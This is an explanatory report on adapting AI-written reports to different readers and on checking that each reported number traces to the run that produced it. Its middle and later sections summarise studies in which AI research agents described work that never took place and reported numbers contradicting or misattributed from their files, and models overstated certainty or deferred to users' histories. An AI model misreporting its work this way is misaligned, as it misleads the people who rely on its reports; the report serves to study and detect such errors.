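The Flesch-Kincaid formula doesn't measure whether a text makes sense. "The p value was high" has five words and six syllables, which puts it at grade 0.5, although few people without statistical training know what a p value is. "The hospital counted readmissions" has four words and ten syllables, so it scores 15.5, but any ward manager would understand it at once. If the model swapped the 70 and the 90 in the manager's version, the score would not change.

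Formulas also agree poorly with people's judgments of readability. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight formulas with human ratings of plain-language summaries and found that most, including Flesch-Kincaid, correlated weakly. The best language model's correlation was 0.56. In *Readability Reconsidered* (2025), LLM judges also came closer to human ratings than formulas did, and methods that use a trained model reached correlations of up to 0.73. A formula can still give a useful warning. The short summaries that models wrote in *Not too long do read* (2025) scored as harder to read than the original abstracts on all seven formulas tested.

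An LLM judge that predicts human ratings well still measures only readers' opinions of a text, which can differ from how well they understand it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's *perceived* understanding of SHAP charts and similar graphics by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, with larger gains for people who had seen fewer such charts. That result doesn't show whether they read the charts correctly. Chan and colleagues measured both opinion and comprehension in ReLay, and readers' ratings of a summary had almost no correlation with their scores on questions about it (at most 0.08 in either direction). They also cite *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), in which readers gave machine-written and human-written summaries similar ratings but understood the human-written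 ones better.

High scores from LLM judges can be equally misleading. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people tried to learn a problem-solving strategy from explanations. The machine-written explanations that judges rated highly gave learners no advantage over working alone. Short expert explanations that focused on the main rule helped the learners who started out stronger. The machine-written ones were longer and better structured, and the judges' criteria included no penalty for being more complicated than the task.

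The strongest evidence that adaptation helps comes from studies that tested readers. In the Google study, Guidroz and colleagues randomly assigned 4,563 people with no background in the subject to original texts, versions simplified by Gemini 1.5 Flash, or both. People given the original texts answered 44.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 48.2% for those given the simplified ones. The gain was largest for biomedical articles, at 14.6 percentage points. The overall gain was about the same when people couldn't look back at the text. Everyone who got a simplified text got the same version, so the experiment shows that simpler text helps outsiders but doesn't test personalization.

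ReLay comes closer to testing it. Each participant read expert summaries of three studies. For three other studies, the participant asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions and then read a summary that took those questions into account. The average comprehension score was 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personalized ones (95% interval for the difference, 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people scored higher with the personalized summaries and 13 scored lower. But the conversation itself may have taught them something, and practice may also have raised the later scores, since everyone read the expert summaries first. A fairer test would give two groups the same chatbot and personalize the summary for only one.

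The type of question affects the result too. In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026), students who saw varied explanations got 88.8% of one set of multiple-choice questions right, and those who saw generic ones got 87.8%. On open-ended questions, varied explanations gave a 7.74% improvement. The multiple-choice questions may have been too easy to show a difference. But open-ended questions need motivated readers. Guidroz and colleagues dropped them after a pilot study because many paid participants wrote answers too short to assess.

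The hospital could write its own questions from the result records. It could ask a few ward managers whether the trial showed that calls work, how many returns per 1,000 patients the calls might prevent, and which readmissions the figures leave out. If several managers answer that the calls prevent 20 returns per 1,000 without mentioning any uncertainty, the sentence with the range needs rewriting, however readable they found it.

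## What adaptation can leave out or distort

A model writing for a statistician may leave out that the hospital's trial counted only returns to that hospital, because a statistician might ask about it anyway. For a ward manager, it may drop the interval to keep the text simple. Either reader could then make a bad decision, even if every sentence in the report is accurate.

### Facts that experts don't receive

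In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models give everyone the same advice on quitting smoking. They wrote 12 short self-introductions that combined four ages (16, 21, 40 and 68) with three levels of stated expertise. For example, one was from a 40-year-old office manager with no medical background and another from a 40-year-old lung specialist. They put each introduction before each of four questions: how to quit, how to quit with gummies, how to quit with a necklace, and how to quit while pregnant. Each model answered every combination five times with an extra instruction and five times without it, for a total of 2,880 answers.

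A program searched the answers for words indicating seven types of fact: nicotine replacement, prescription drugs, behavioral therapy, withdrawal symptoms, health risks, telephone quitlines and stopping abruptly. Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer of these facts than they gave novices. One answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the lung specialist contained only two of the seven types and discussed the shame health workers feel about smoking.

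The models may treat a claim of expertise as a sign that the reader already knows the basics. But a lung specialist can know that a drug exists without having considered taking it. Yousefi and colleagues caution that the introductions also differed in occupation and smoking history, so they can't attribute the gap to expertise alone. They also didn't check the program's counts against counts by human readers, and word matching could miss a fact expressed in specialist terms.

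The extra instruction imposed a *factual floor*, a list of core facts that the model had to give every user when relevant. The model could still adapt its vocabulary, tone and examples. The table shows the gap between novices and experts without the floor, and the average number of facts on the three questions that didn't involve pregnancy.

| Model | Novices minus experts, without floor | Average facts, without floor | Average facts, with floor |
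|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.43 | 3.71 | 5.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.99 | 4.10 | 4.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 5.01 | 5.14 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.52 | 6.14 | 5.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.34 | 4.41 | 5.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 4.86 | 6.05 |

The floor narrowed the expert gap in three of the five models that had such a gap. Grok 4.3 gave fewer facts with the floor. Part of that drop was intended, because the instruction ruled out methods without good evidence, and Grok mostly stopped mentioning abrupt quitting. But its answers also shrank from 622 to 296 words, and the share that mentioned health risks fell from 83% to 63%, although the instruction required mentioning them. A floor that works with one model therefore still needs to be tested with others.

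The most striking difference between age groups was how often the models named prescription drugs. Without the floor, they named them to 16-year-olds 32 to 67 percentage points less often than to the age group that heard about them most. With the floor, the largest gap between age groups was 10 points. The smaller gap isn't clearly an improvement, because US guidelines don't recommend these drugs for minors, for lack of evidence. A good answer could name the drugs and explain why they aren't the first choice at 16. A floor may therefore need exceptions, like the one Yousefi and colleagues included for pregnancy. The hospital's floor is simpler, since the trial's result is the same for every reader.

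### Thinner answers to plainly worded questions

Models can also leave out facts because of how a reader words a question. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 60 low-risk health questions and worded each one in ways that suggest high or low health literacy. The low-literacy versions used less technical and less structured wording. The study also varied the language (English or Chinese), formality and framing, for a total of 4,320 prompts. Five models answered every prompt, and GPT-5.4-mini scored the answers from 1 (best) to 5 against a checklist of what each answer should contain.

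The models almost never avoided a question, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But low-literacy wording worsened the scores for oversimplification by 0.117 points on average, completeness by 0.099 and advice on next steps by 0.078. These effects are small, though the oversimplification score worsened for all five models. Colloquial wording alone did not affect that score.

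The gap between the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, was 0.79 points, so the choice of model mattered more than the wording. Some of the effect may also come from the clearer context in the high-literacy questions, which makes a full answer easier to write.

Xu and colleagues then told the models to keep the medical content the same for everyone and adapt only the language. The oversimplification score improved from 2.32 to 2.14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 2.25 to 2.12 for Qwen3.6-Plus. GPT-5.4 and Llama improved slightly, and DeepSeek got worse, from 2.16 to 2.21. Most models' answers therefore became fuller on average, but the scores are averaged over all prompts, so they don't measure whether the gap between readers closed.

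### When the user's history supplies the answer

Suppose the ward manager asked the system last month about the earlier trial, and the saved conversation includes that trial's 40% reduction. If the manager now asks how much the hospital's own calls helped, the model may answer 40%.

*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces PFQABench, a test that measures errors of this kind. It pairs each of 500 users' conversation histories with two questions. One requires the history, and the other asks for a general fact that is on a similar topic but isn't in the history. The researchers count an error as caused by personalization if the model answers correctly without the history but incorrectly with it.

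With retrieved history in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B answered 35.6% of the personal questions correctly but only 8.8% of the factual ones. Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 38.8% of the personal questions and 30.0% of the factual ones. Adding more history lowered the factual scores further.

Sun and colleagues describe this as models agreeing with users instead of stating the truth. But the histories only cover related topics and weren't chosen for containing mistaken opinions, so the test mainly shows that models get distracted. The prompt also included the instruction to answer "based on the relevant chat history", which makes the error more likely. Larger current models with a more careful prompt may do much better.

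Their remedy changes the numbers that the model computes internally while it generates its answer. Let h′ be these numbers at one layer of the model when the prompt includes the history, and let v be the difference that the history makes. A small classifier reads h′ and estimates the probability p that the history is interfering with a factual answer. The method then replaces h′ with

h′ − v, if p ≥ τ

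h′ + γ(p − 0.5)s, if p < τ

The first line removes the effect of the history when p reaches the threshold τ. The second line makes a smaller adjustment. Here s is the direction from typical personal answers toward typical factual ones, and γ sets the strength. If p is below 0.5, the adjustment makes the model rely more on the history.

With this method, Llama's factual score rose from 8.8% to 80.4%, while its personal score fell only from 35.6% to 34.8%. Most of the gain came from removing the history's effect, since the smaller adjustment alone raised the factual score to just 31.2%. The classifier may have learned only to tell general-knowledge questions from personal ones, because its training examples came from those two groups. A single sentence in a report can depend on both general knowledge and personal information.

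Sun and colleagues also had small models learn facts from larger ones. The small models' accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the larger models used a history. But larger models with a history were told to answer concisely, while those without one were told to explain in detail, as if to a beginner, so the history may not account for the whole drop.

The method needs access to the model's internal numbers, which commercial services usually don't provide. A report writer can get much of the benefit by leaving the history out of the prompt when the model drafts the findings, and adding the reader profile only when the model adapts the wording.

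### Claims that become stronger in simpler words

The sentence "Calls cut readmissions by 22%" is easy to read, but it presents an uncertain result as established. Although the number matches record A4, the record's interval runs from 41% fewer readmissions to 2% more, which includes no effect.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three ways a summary can make a conclusion broader than its source. The table applies them to the hospital's trial and adds the loss of uncertainty.

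| Change | Supported | Overstated |
|---|---|---|
| From the people studied to people in general | "Fewer of the trial's patients came back after calls." | "Patients benefit from calls." |
| From past to present | "Readmissions were lower with calls." | "Readmissions are lower with calls." |
| From a finding to a recommendation | "Readmissions were lower with calls." | "Hospitals should call patients after discharge." |
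| From uncertain to certain | "Calls may have reduced readmissions." | "Calls reduced readmissions." |

"Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research" compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20% had a broad conclusion, as did 46% to 93% of the summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B, depending on the model and prompt. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in model-written summaries as in summaries by human experts. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion in summaries of abstracts.

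These models date from 2025 or earlier. The study counts a conclusion broader than the source's as an overgeneralization even if the evidence would justify it, so it measures departures from the source rather than false statements.

Newer models still change how certain a claim sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite single sentences from research papers as news and paraphrase single sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then judged which version sounded more certain. People often disagree about such comparisons, but the model's judgments matched the average human rating better than a typical individual's did.

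| Model | News, certainty changed | News, certainty increased | Radiology, certainty changed | Radiology, certainty increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

GPT-5.4 made research findings sound less certain about twice as often as it made them sound more certain. Understating certainty can also mislead readers. In radiology, all three models mostly erred by sounding too certain. These errors can build up when agents rewrite each other's notes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

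No simple setting prevents changes in certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend reducing the randomness with which software picks each token, but Belem and colleagues found that removing it made these changes more common. Their instructions to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty lowered the share of altered news sentences from 64.3% to 41.9%, and increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common. It's safer to store the interval and the strongest permitted wording with the result, as claim-locked reporting does.

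A faithful summary can also repeat an overstatement from its source. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than discussion sections. A system that retrieves the abstract of the earlier trial should therefore also retrieve its discussion section.

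Small changes in wording can distort a result. Im and Färber (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, had GPT-4o mini simplify summaries of computer science papers, and experts then edited 47 of the simplified versions. One original summary described entries in a language database as "not suitable" for direct use in generating text. The model wrote that using them was "not easy", and the expert restored the stronger limitation. In another summary, the model changed an F1 score, which combines two kinds of error, to "accuracy" and added that the system performed "quite well". The corpus gives examples of such errors but doesn't measure how often they occur.

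Some readers also interpret the same sentence more broadly than others. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate how widely research conclusions apply, on a five-point scale. For unqualified statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", psychologists' ratings were 0.32 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the statements as even more widely applicable than laypeople did. A version for readers without research training therefore needs to state the limits of the findings more explicitly than the expert version does.

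When asked how to report a finding, 64% of people preferred "this study suggests" and 6% preferred the unqualified statement. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified statement 52% of the time. For the hospital, adding the three words "in this trial" makes the scope clear.

### When a shorter version is better

Leaving something out can help the reader. A statistician doesn't need a definition of a confidence interval, and a ward manager may learn more from a short report than from a complete one they give up on halfway through. In Im and Färber's study, scientists from other fields found the simplified summary easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons. Guidroz and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence because it measured comprehension, and simpler texts improved test scores.

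The smoking audit and MIRA, by contrast, give higher scores to answers that contain more facts. Neither tested whether readers understood the extra facts or made better decisions with them.

Simplifying doesn't have to distort the result. When Belem and colleagues had five models simplify radiology sentences for patients, four changed the certainty less often than when they paraphrased the sentences. Shorter answers can also contain more facts. With the factual floor, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers about smoking shrank from 1,123 to 597 words, while the average number of facts rose from 4.41 to 5.77. If the hospital needs a shorter report, it can cut background and repetition before the interval.

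### Testing a version fact by fact

The hospital can write its list of required facts from the result records before any model starts to adapt the text. It can then check each version against the list. Take two short versions for the ward manager:

> **A.** Calls cut readmissions by 22%.
>
> **B.** In our trial, 70 of every 1,000 patients who got calls came back within 30 days, compared with 90 of every 1,000 who didn't. The result is promising, but more research is needed.

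| Required fact | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer patients came back with calls | Yes | Yes |
| 70 per 1,000 came back, compared with 90 | No, only the relative change | Yes |
| The true effect could be from 42 fewer to 2 more per 1,000 | No | No |
| The result covers this trial's patients, within 30 days | No | Yes |
| Only returns to this hospital count | No | No |

Version B's caveat, "more research is needed," fits almost any study and doesn't tell the manager that the calls may have made no difference. Two more sentences would supply the missing facts: "The true effect could be anything from 42 fewer to 2 more. We didn't count returns to other hospitals."

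The check has to cover what a sentence means as well as which words it contains. In the smoking audit, five models responded to the floor's pregnancy exception by naming prescription drugs and advising against them. The program counted these warnings as mentions, as it did recommendations. A person or an LLM judge should answer a specific question for each fact, such as "Does the text say that the calls may have had no effect?", and quote the sentence that supports the answer.

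A list of required facts won't catch claims the model has added, such as "promising" in version B. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) used six criteria to score clinical trial summaries that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for clinicians, patients and insurers. The criteria were accurate numbers, coverage of the main outcomes, harms, statistical claims, unsupported claims, and balance between favorable and unfavorable results. The summaries did worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55 out of 3. An automatic measure of whether the trial record supported each sentence was almost uncorrelated with the human scores on this criterion (−0.06).

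Williams found no consistent difference between the three audiences, which suggests that writing for patients doesn't necessarily make a summary less faithful. But the study had only 51 summaries, all scored by one person, with fewer than six for each combination of model and audience, so it could easily have missed a difference.

The hospital therefore needs to check that each required fact appears in the version and that a record or passage supports each claim in the version. It has to repeat both checks, like the citation check, after every revision.

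## Tracing each number back to the run that produced it

Suppose the hospital's analysts ran their script twice. Run 11 counted planned returns for surgery as readmissions and gave a rate of 9.3% for patients without calls. Run 12 left out the planned returns and gave 9.0%. If the draft says 9.3%, the hospital's code did calculate that number, but for a definition of readmission that the report doesn't use.

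A claim-bound token identifies the record its number came from, so code can look the record up. If a draft also contains untagged numbers, a checker has to work out which run and measure each one came from.

### Papers by nine research agents

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI agents to write follow-up papers to 15 studies in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. An author of each study, usually a scientist at a US national laboratory, proposed the follow-up and set the conditions the new paper had to meet. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, ran its own experiments, and submitted a paper with its code and logs.

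GPT-6 Astra then graded all 135 papers four times. None met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, which a paper fails if it misses any one of about 18 criteria. Papers also described work that never took place, and 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. Such contradictions appeared in 14 of the 15 papers by Claude Opus 5, 14 by Kimi K3, 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol and none by GPT-6 Astra, although GPT-6 Astra was also the judge.

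An agent can get a number wrong by inventing it or by taking it from the wrong experiment. To find out which happened more often, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, compared 256 numbers from 18 of the papers with the agents' result files by hand:

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
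| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, measure or run | 47 |
| Not found | No available file supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | A setting, such as a threshold, or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the files but belonged to something else. That share is 81% after weighting to correct for the extra numbers in the sample that the researchers' own checker had accepted. The six that nobody found may also be real, since an agent can calculate a value without saving it or quote one from an earlier study.

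The misattributed numbers fell into a few recurring patterns:

| Pattern | In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
| Wrong model | A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the baseline it was meant to beat |
| Wrong averaging | A mean over three repeated runs | The value from one run |
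| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for the control | An error of 0.1437 for another version of the method |
| Unrelated line | A multiplier of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | A result of 0.1000 | A value in a configuration file |

A second annotator independently labeled 48 of the numbers and mostly agreed with the first (Cohen's kappa 0.89). When the first annotator relabeled 20 earlier numbers, five labels changed, all to "wrong source", so the count of 47 may be slightly low.

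### Why searching for the value fails

Searching the result files for each number in the draft is a weak check, because a misattributed number is in the files by definition. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this search accepted every traceable number, but also 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones.

Wrong numbers also match values in large result files by chance. When the researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers, 88% of the altered numbers still matched a value. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) ran a similar test on ten other code repositories, with 3,217 to 579,052 stored values each. Its search found a plausible match for 94.8% of the real numbers and 91.2% of the shifted ones.

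These chance matches also make the 81% harder to interpret. An invented number would probably match some entry too, and an annotator could label it "wrong source". The share of unsupported numbers found in the files is therefore not strong evidence that agents rarely invent results. The patterns are better evidence, because a baseline's score printed as the new method's score is unlikely to be a coincidence, while a match with a timing line could be.

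### How the checker identifies a source

The checker by Alfaqeeh and colleagues is ordinary code without a language model. It extracts every number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It also records context, which is the surrounding 160 characters for a number in a sentence and the row label, column header and caption for a number in a table.

It then collects the values in the agent's result files and logs, along with their labels. It leaves out code, notes and the paper itself. An early version didn't exclude every copy of the paper, so it could treat a number as supported because it appeared in a copy.

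**Value match.** The checker looks for stored values that round to the reported number. With v as the reported number, d as its number of decimal places and u as a stored value, the two match if

|λu − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

Here λ is 1, or either 1 or 100 for a percentage, so that 8.04% can match a stored 0.0804.

**Context score.** The checker compares the words around the number with the words in each matching entry's label and file name:

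score = |C ∩ E| / ( √|C ∪ E| × √|C| )

C is the set of content words around the reported number, and E is the set of words that identify the entry. The numerator counts the words they share. Dividing by the size of the combined set keeps a long, general label from scoring well just because it contains many words.

Suppose the hospital's draft says "The readmission rate in the control group was 9.0% for adult patients discharged home in spring." Without words like "the" and "was", the sentence has nine content words. The matching entry is labeled "run12 / control / readmission_rate", which makes four words, and three of them are in the sentence. The combined set has 9 + 4 − 3 = 10 words, so the score is

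3 / (√10 × √9) = 3 / 9.49 ≈ 0.32

The checker skips entries from bulk data, such as tables with more than 200 rows, because reported results rarely come directly from such data. It keeps the highest score among the remaining matches.

**Comparison with decoys.** A good score can still be luck if the files contain many similar results. The checker therefore creates up to ten *decoys*, which are nearby values in the same sentence. It changes the last decimal place by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in each direction, so the decoys for 9.0% run from 8.0% to 10.0%. It scores each one like the real number and calculates

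p = (1 + decoys that score at least as high as the real number) / (1 + number of decoys)

If none of ten decoys scores as high, p is 1/11, or 0.09. If one does, p is 2/11, or 0.18.

**Verdict.** The checker *certifies* a number if its context score is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. If it finds no matching value outside bulk data, it labels the number *untraced*. It labels all other numbers *unattributed*, meaning a matching value exists but the checker can't determine whether it is the right one.

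In one case from the study, a paper reported that an entropy measure rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched, and the better one, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", had a stored value of 0.87487. It scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the checker certified the number. Another paper gave 0.1000 as a model's result. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker left the number unattributed. The human annotators agreed with both results.

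The checker can certify a number from the wrong run. In the hospital's folder, the entry for run 11 has the same label as the current run's entry apart from the run number. A draft that prints run 11's outdated 9.3% therefore also scores 0.32, and none of its decoys equals 9.0%, so the checker certifies it. If run 11 had given 9.4%, each run's value would have been a decoy for the other, and the checker would have certified neither, including the correct 9.0%. The hospital can avoid both problems by moving run 11's files out of the folder before the check.

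### How many numbers the checker settles

Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the thresholds before labeling any numbers. They then tested the checker on eight papers that they had set aside during development:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of certified numbers that are traceable | 27 of 29, or 93% |
| Recall | Share of traceable numbers that the checker certifies | 34% |
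| Coverage | Share of all reported results that the checker certifies | 23% |

The last two results are weighted to represent all the numbers in the papers. Across both samples, 78 of 85 certified numbers (92%; 95% interval, 84% to 97%) were traceable.

The context score is the main safeguard against misattributed numbers. Adding it to the search raised precision from 77% to 92%. The decoy test didn't raise precision further on the labeled numbers, and it reduced recall. But it cut the share of deliberately altered values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%, which matters if an agent invents a number that happens to match a suitable label. A team that worries mainly about misattribution could leave out the decoy test and certify more numbers.

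Decoys may be less useful in large projects. When Nguyen and Bagci added their own decoy test to a different search method, the test passed only 7.4% of the real numbers in the ten repositories and 1.2% of the shifted ones.

### Numbers the checker can't certify

Most of the numbers the checker didn't certify were right. Annotators could trace 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers in the eight test papers, or 57% after weighting. In the development sample, the share was 72%. Treating every uncertified number as false would therefore be wrong more than half the time.

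Of 37 traceable numbers that the checker missed, it had found the correct entry for 13, but the score was slightly too low, often because a sentence with several results contained many unrelated words. For 6, decoys matched similar entries equally well. For the other 18, a different entry scored higher than the correct one.

A check may also fail because files are missing. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, tried to audit 188 repositories by research agents and classified 92 as unverifiable rather than inconsistent. In 79 of those 92, a dataset or trained model was no longer available.

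*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a stricter rule. The system stores every value that its experiments produce and rejects a paper if a number in the abstract or results matches none of them. It compares a number only with values from the same experimental condition, which helps prevent misattribution. This rule makes sense if the store is complete, but it would reject a paper that reports a correct difference between two stored values unless the system had stored the difference too.

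Certification rates are also a poor way to rank agents. The checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's and 8% to 17% in those of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the two OpenAI agents' numbers are easier to trace to a source, arguing that the checker's recall was about the same for GPT-5.6 Sol (50%) as for the others (49%). But if about nine in ten of its certifications for GPT-6 Astra were correct, its recall for that agent must have been roughly 70% or more. Clearer labels in the files may therefore explain part of the gap in certification rates.

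### Language models as verifiers

A language model can recognize a paraphrase that shares no words with a file's labels. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same material the annotators had seen: the labeling guide, the text around each number and the three best-matching entries. They compared it with the checker on 129 numbers that had played no part in adjusting any method, of which 94 were traceable:

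| Method | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 94 | 74% | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Checker and Claude Opus 5.5 agree | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

Recall is higher here than the 34% above because these figures are unweighted and the sample contains extra certified numbers.

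The model found far more of the traceable numbers than the checker did, at the same precision. But it also accepted 19 of the study's 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted 7. All 19 that the model accepted were real values from the wrong source.

Requiring the checker and the model to agree removed five of the checker's six mistakes in this test without losing any of its correct certifications. A team can therefore accept a number with some confidence when it passes both checks, though 52 numbers is a small sample. When only the model accepted a number, it was right 80% of the time, so a person should still look at those cases. The checker also selected the three entries given to the model, so the model can't recognize the right source if it isn't among them.

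Language models can also report errors that don't exist. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) asked models whether companies' financial statements were consistent. In 9 of 14 test runs, the model reported errors in 95% to 100% of the statements that had none. One run produced no false alarms, so the problem is avoidable, and the checklist in the prompt may have led the models to report errors. Before relying on a verifier, a team should test it on correct reports as well as faulty ones.

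### Programmed rules and varied labels

Clinical trial reports repeat the same figures across many tables, and code can check whether they agree. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes PROVE, a system that does this. It recalculates percentages, such as the 7.0% reported for 84 out of 1,200 patients. Other rules check that an estimate's interval is plausible, that a subgroup of side effects isn't larger than the group containing it, and that related tables use the same number of patients.

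A rule only works if the code can identify what a row contains, but a row labeled "objective response" in one table may be labeled differently in another. In PROVE, a language model matches each label to a standard term, and programmed rules then check whether the numbers are right. Each finding lists the rule, the expected and observed values, and their location.

Lu and colleagues simulated ten cancer trials, produced a full set of tables for each, and planted 15 errors in every set. When the labels matched the terms in the rules, the system found every error even without a language model. They then reworded the labels and compared ways of matching them:

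| How the system matched labels | Share of errors found | Share of findings that were real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 52.7% | 98.6% |
| Similar spelling | 58.8% | 98.8% |
| Embeddings | 52.7% | 98.6% |
| Language model (ChatGPT 5.2) | 99.3% | 100% |
| Manual review, without PROVE | 46.7% | 52.6% |

The numerical rules were the same in the first four rows, so the gain came from understanding the labels. Seven biostatisticians did the manual review. Each checked one set for 15 minutes to an hour, much less time than a real review would take.

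The 99.3% applies only to the kinds of error PROVE has rules for, since the planted errors came from those rules. Real reports contain other errors, and their tables can be harder to read. The rules also mostly test whether figures agree with one another, so they could miss outdated tables if every table in a report came from run 11.

Simple rules can also flag correct text. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model that audits the files with quick rules, such as flagging a change of sign or a number that doesn't appear in the cited log file. On 16 small research projects, the rules blocked five of the seven faulty ones, including one for a reason unrelated to its fault, and two of the nine sound ones. One sound report said a result was "1.4598 percentage points below" another, while the log contained −1.4598. It's better to pass such warnings to a reviewer than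 to block the report.

### Rerunning the calculation

The checker has to guess which result a sentence refers to unless the agent that wrote the sentence states it. In Nguyen and Bagci's system, the writing agent adds a *recipe* for each number, consisting of a one-line description and a few lines of code that calculate the unrounded value from the original data. For the hospital's 9.0%, the recipe would count the patients without calls who came back within 30 days and divide by 1,200. The system runs the recipe and checks whether the result rounds to the printed number. The recipe can't contain that number or read a data file that the agent created or changed while writing.

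The test covered 300 numbers that Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had added or changed while revising papers. People recalculated 122 of them, including all the suspicious ones, and found 16 errors, such as a wrong denominator or a rounding slip. Rerunning the recipes caught 14 of the errors, an audit by Claude Opus 5.5 caught 12, and a search for stored values caught 3. Together, the recipes and the audit caught all 16.

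Rerunning also flagged 24 of 193 numbers that two model audits had judged correct. In 8 of these cases, the recipe calculated the wrong quantity. A recipe with this fault can also hide an error. One paper reported 14 data series and its recipe also counted 14, but two were variants of others, so the right answer was 12. Similarly, a recipe that reads run 11's data would confirm the 9.3%, so someone still has to compare the recipe's description with the sentence that reports the number.

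A related approach traces the numbers after the paper is finished. In *FabScore*, a coding agent reads and runs the code behind each reported number, and can label a number "unverifiable". Human reviewers confirmed 98.6% of the fabrications it reported.

Nguyen and Bagci also tested when to run the check. They planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise them:

| Check | Average errors left per paper |
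|---|---|
| None | 3.08 |
| A command the agent could choose to run | 2.96 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 at the end, followed by a revision | 0.12 |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 |

Blocking faulty edits also left no errors, but took more than twice as many steps as sending a message. The planted errors were all in numbers that already had a correct recipe, so they were easier to catch than most errors would be. Still, the audit at the end did almost as well as the automatic check. Unlike Singh and Pawar's final check, the audit could send the text back for correction.

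### An order of checks

A team could combine these methods by starting with the cheapest and leaving only the unclear cases to people:

1. Store every run under its own identifier, with its inputs, outputs, errors and retries, and never overwrite it. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, couldn't test whether agents' statements had support because the software had rewritten some logs with empty outputs.
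2. Give each result a descriptive label, such as "control / readmission_rate", and move the files of replaced runs elsewhere.
3. Compare tagged numbers with their records, and use simple rules to check percentages, totals, units and signs. If tables use varied labels, let a language model match them to standard terms.
4. Rerun the recipe for each calculated number after every edit, and send any mismatch back to the writing agent.
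5. Run the context and decoy checks on the remaining numbers. Accept those that a language model also accepts.
6. Have a person review the rest, starting with the numbers on which the checks disagree.
7. Correct the numbers that turn out to be wrong. Mark the ones nobody can trace as unverified, or leave them out.

A study of answers about heart disease guidelines supports having people first review the claims on which models disagree. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. Of the claims that a second model had disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the others. The first figure comes from only about 11 claims, and some undisputed claims were wrong too, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the accepted numbers.

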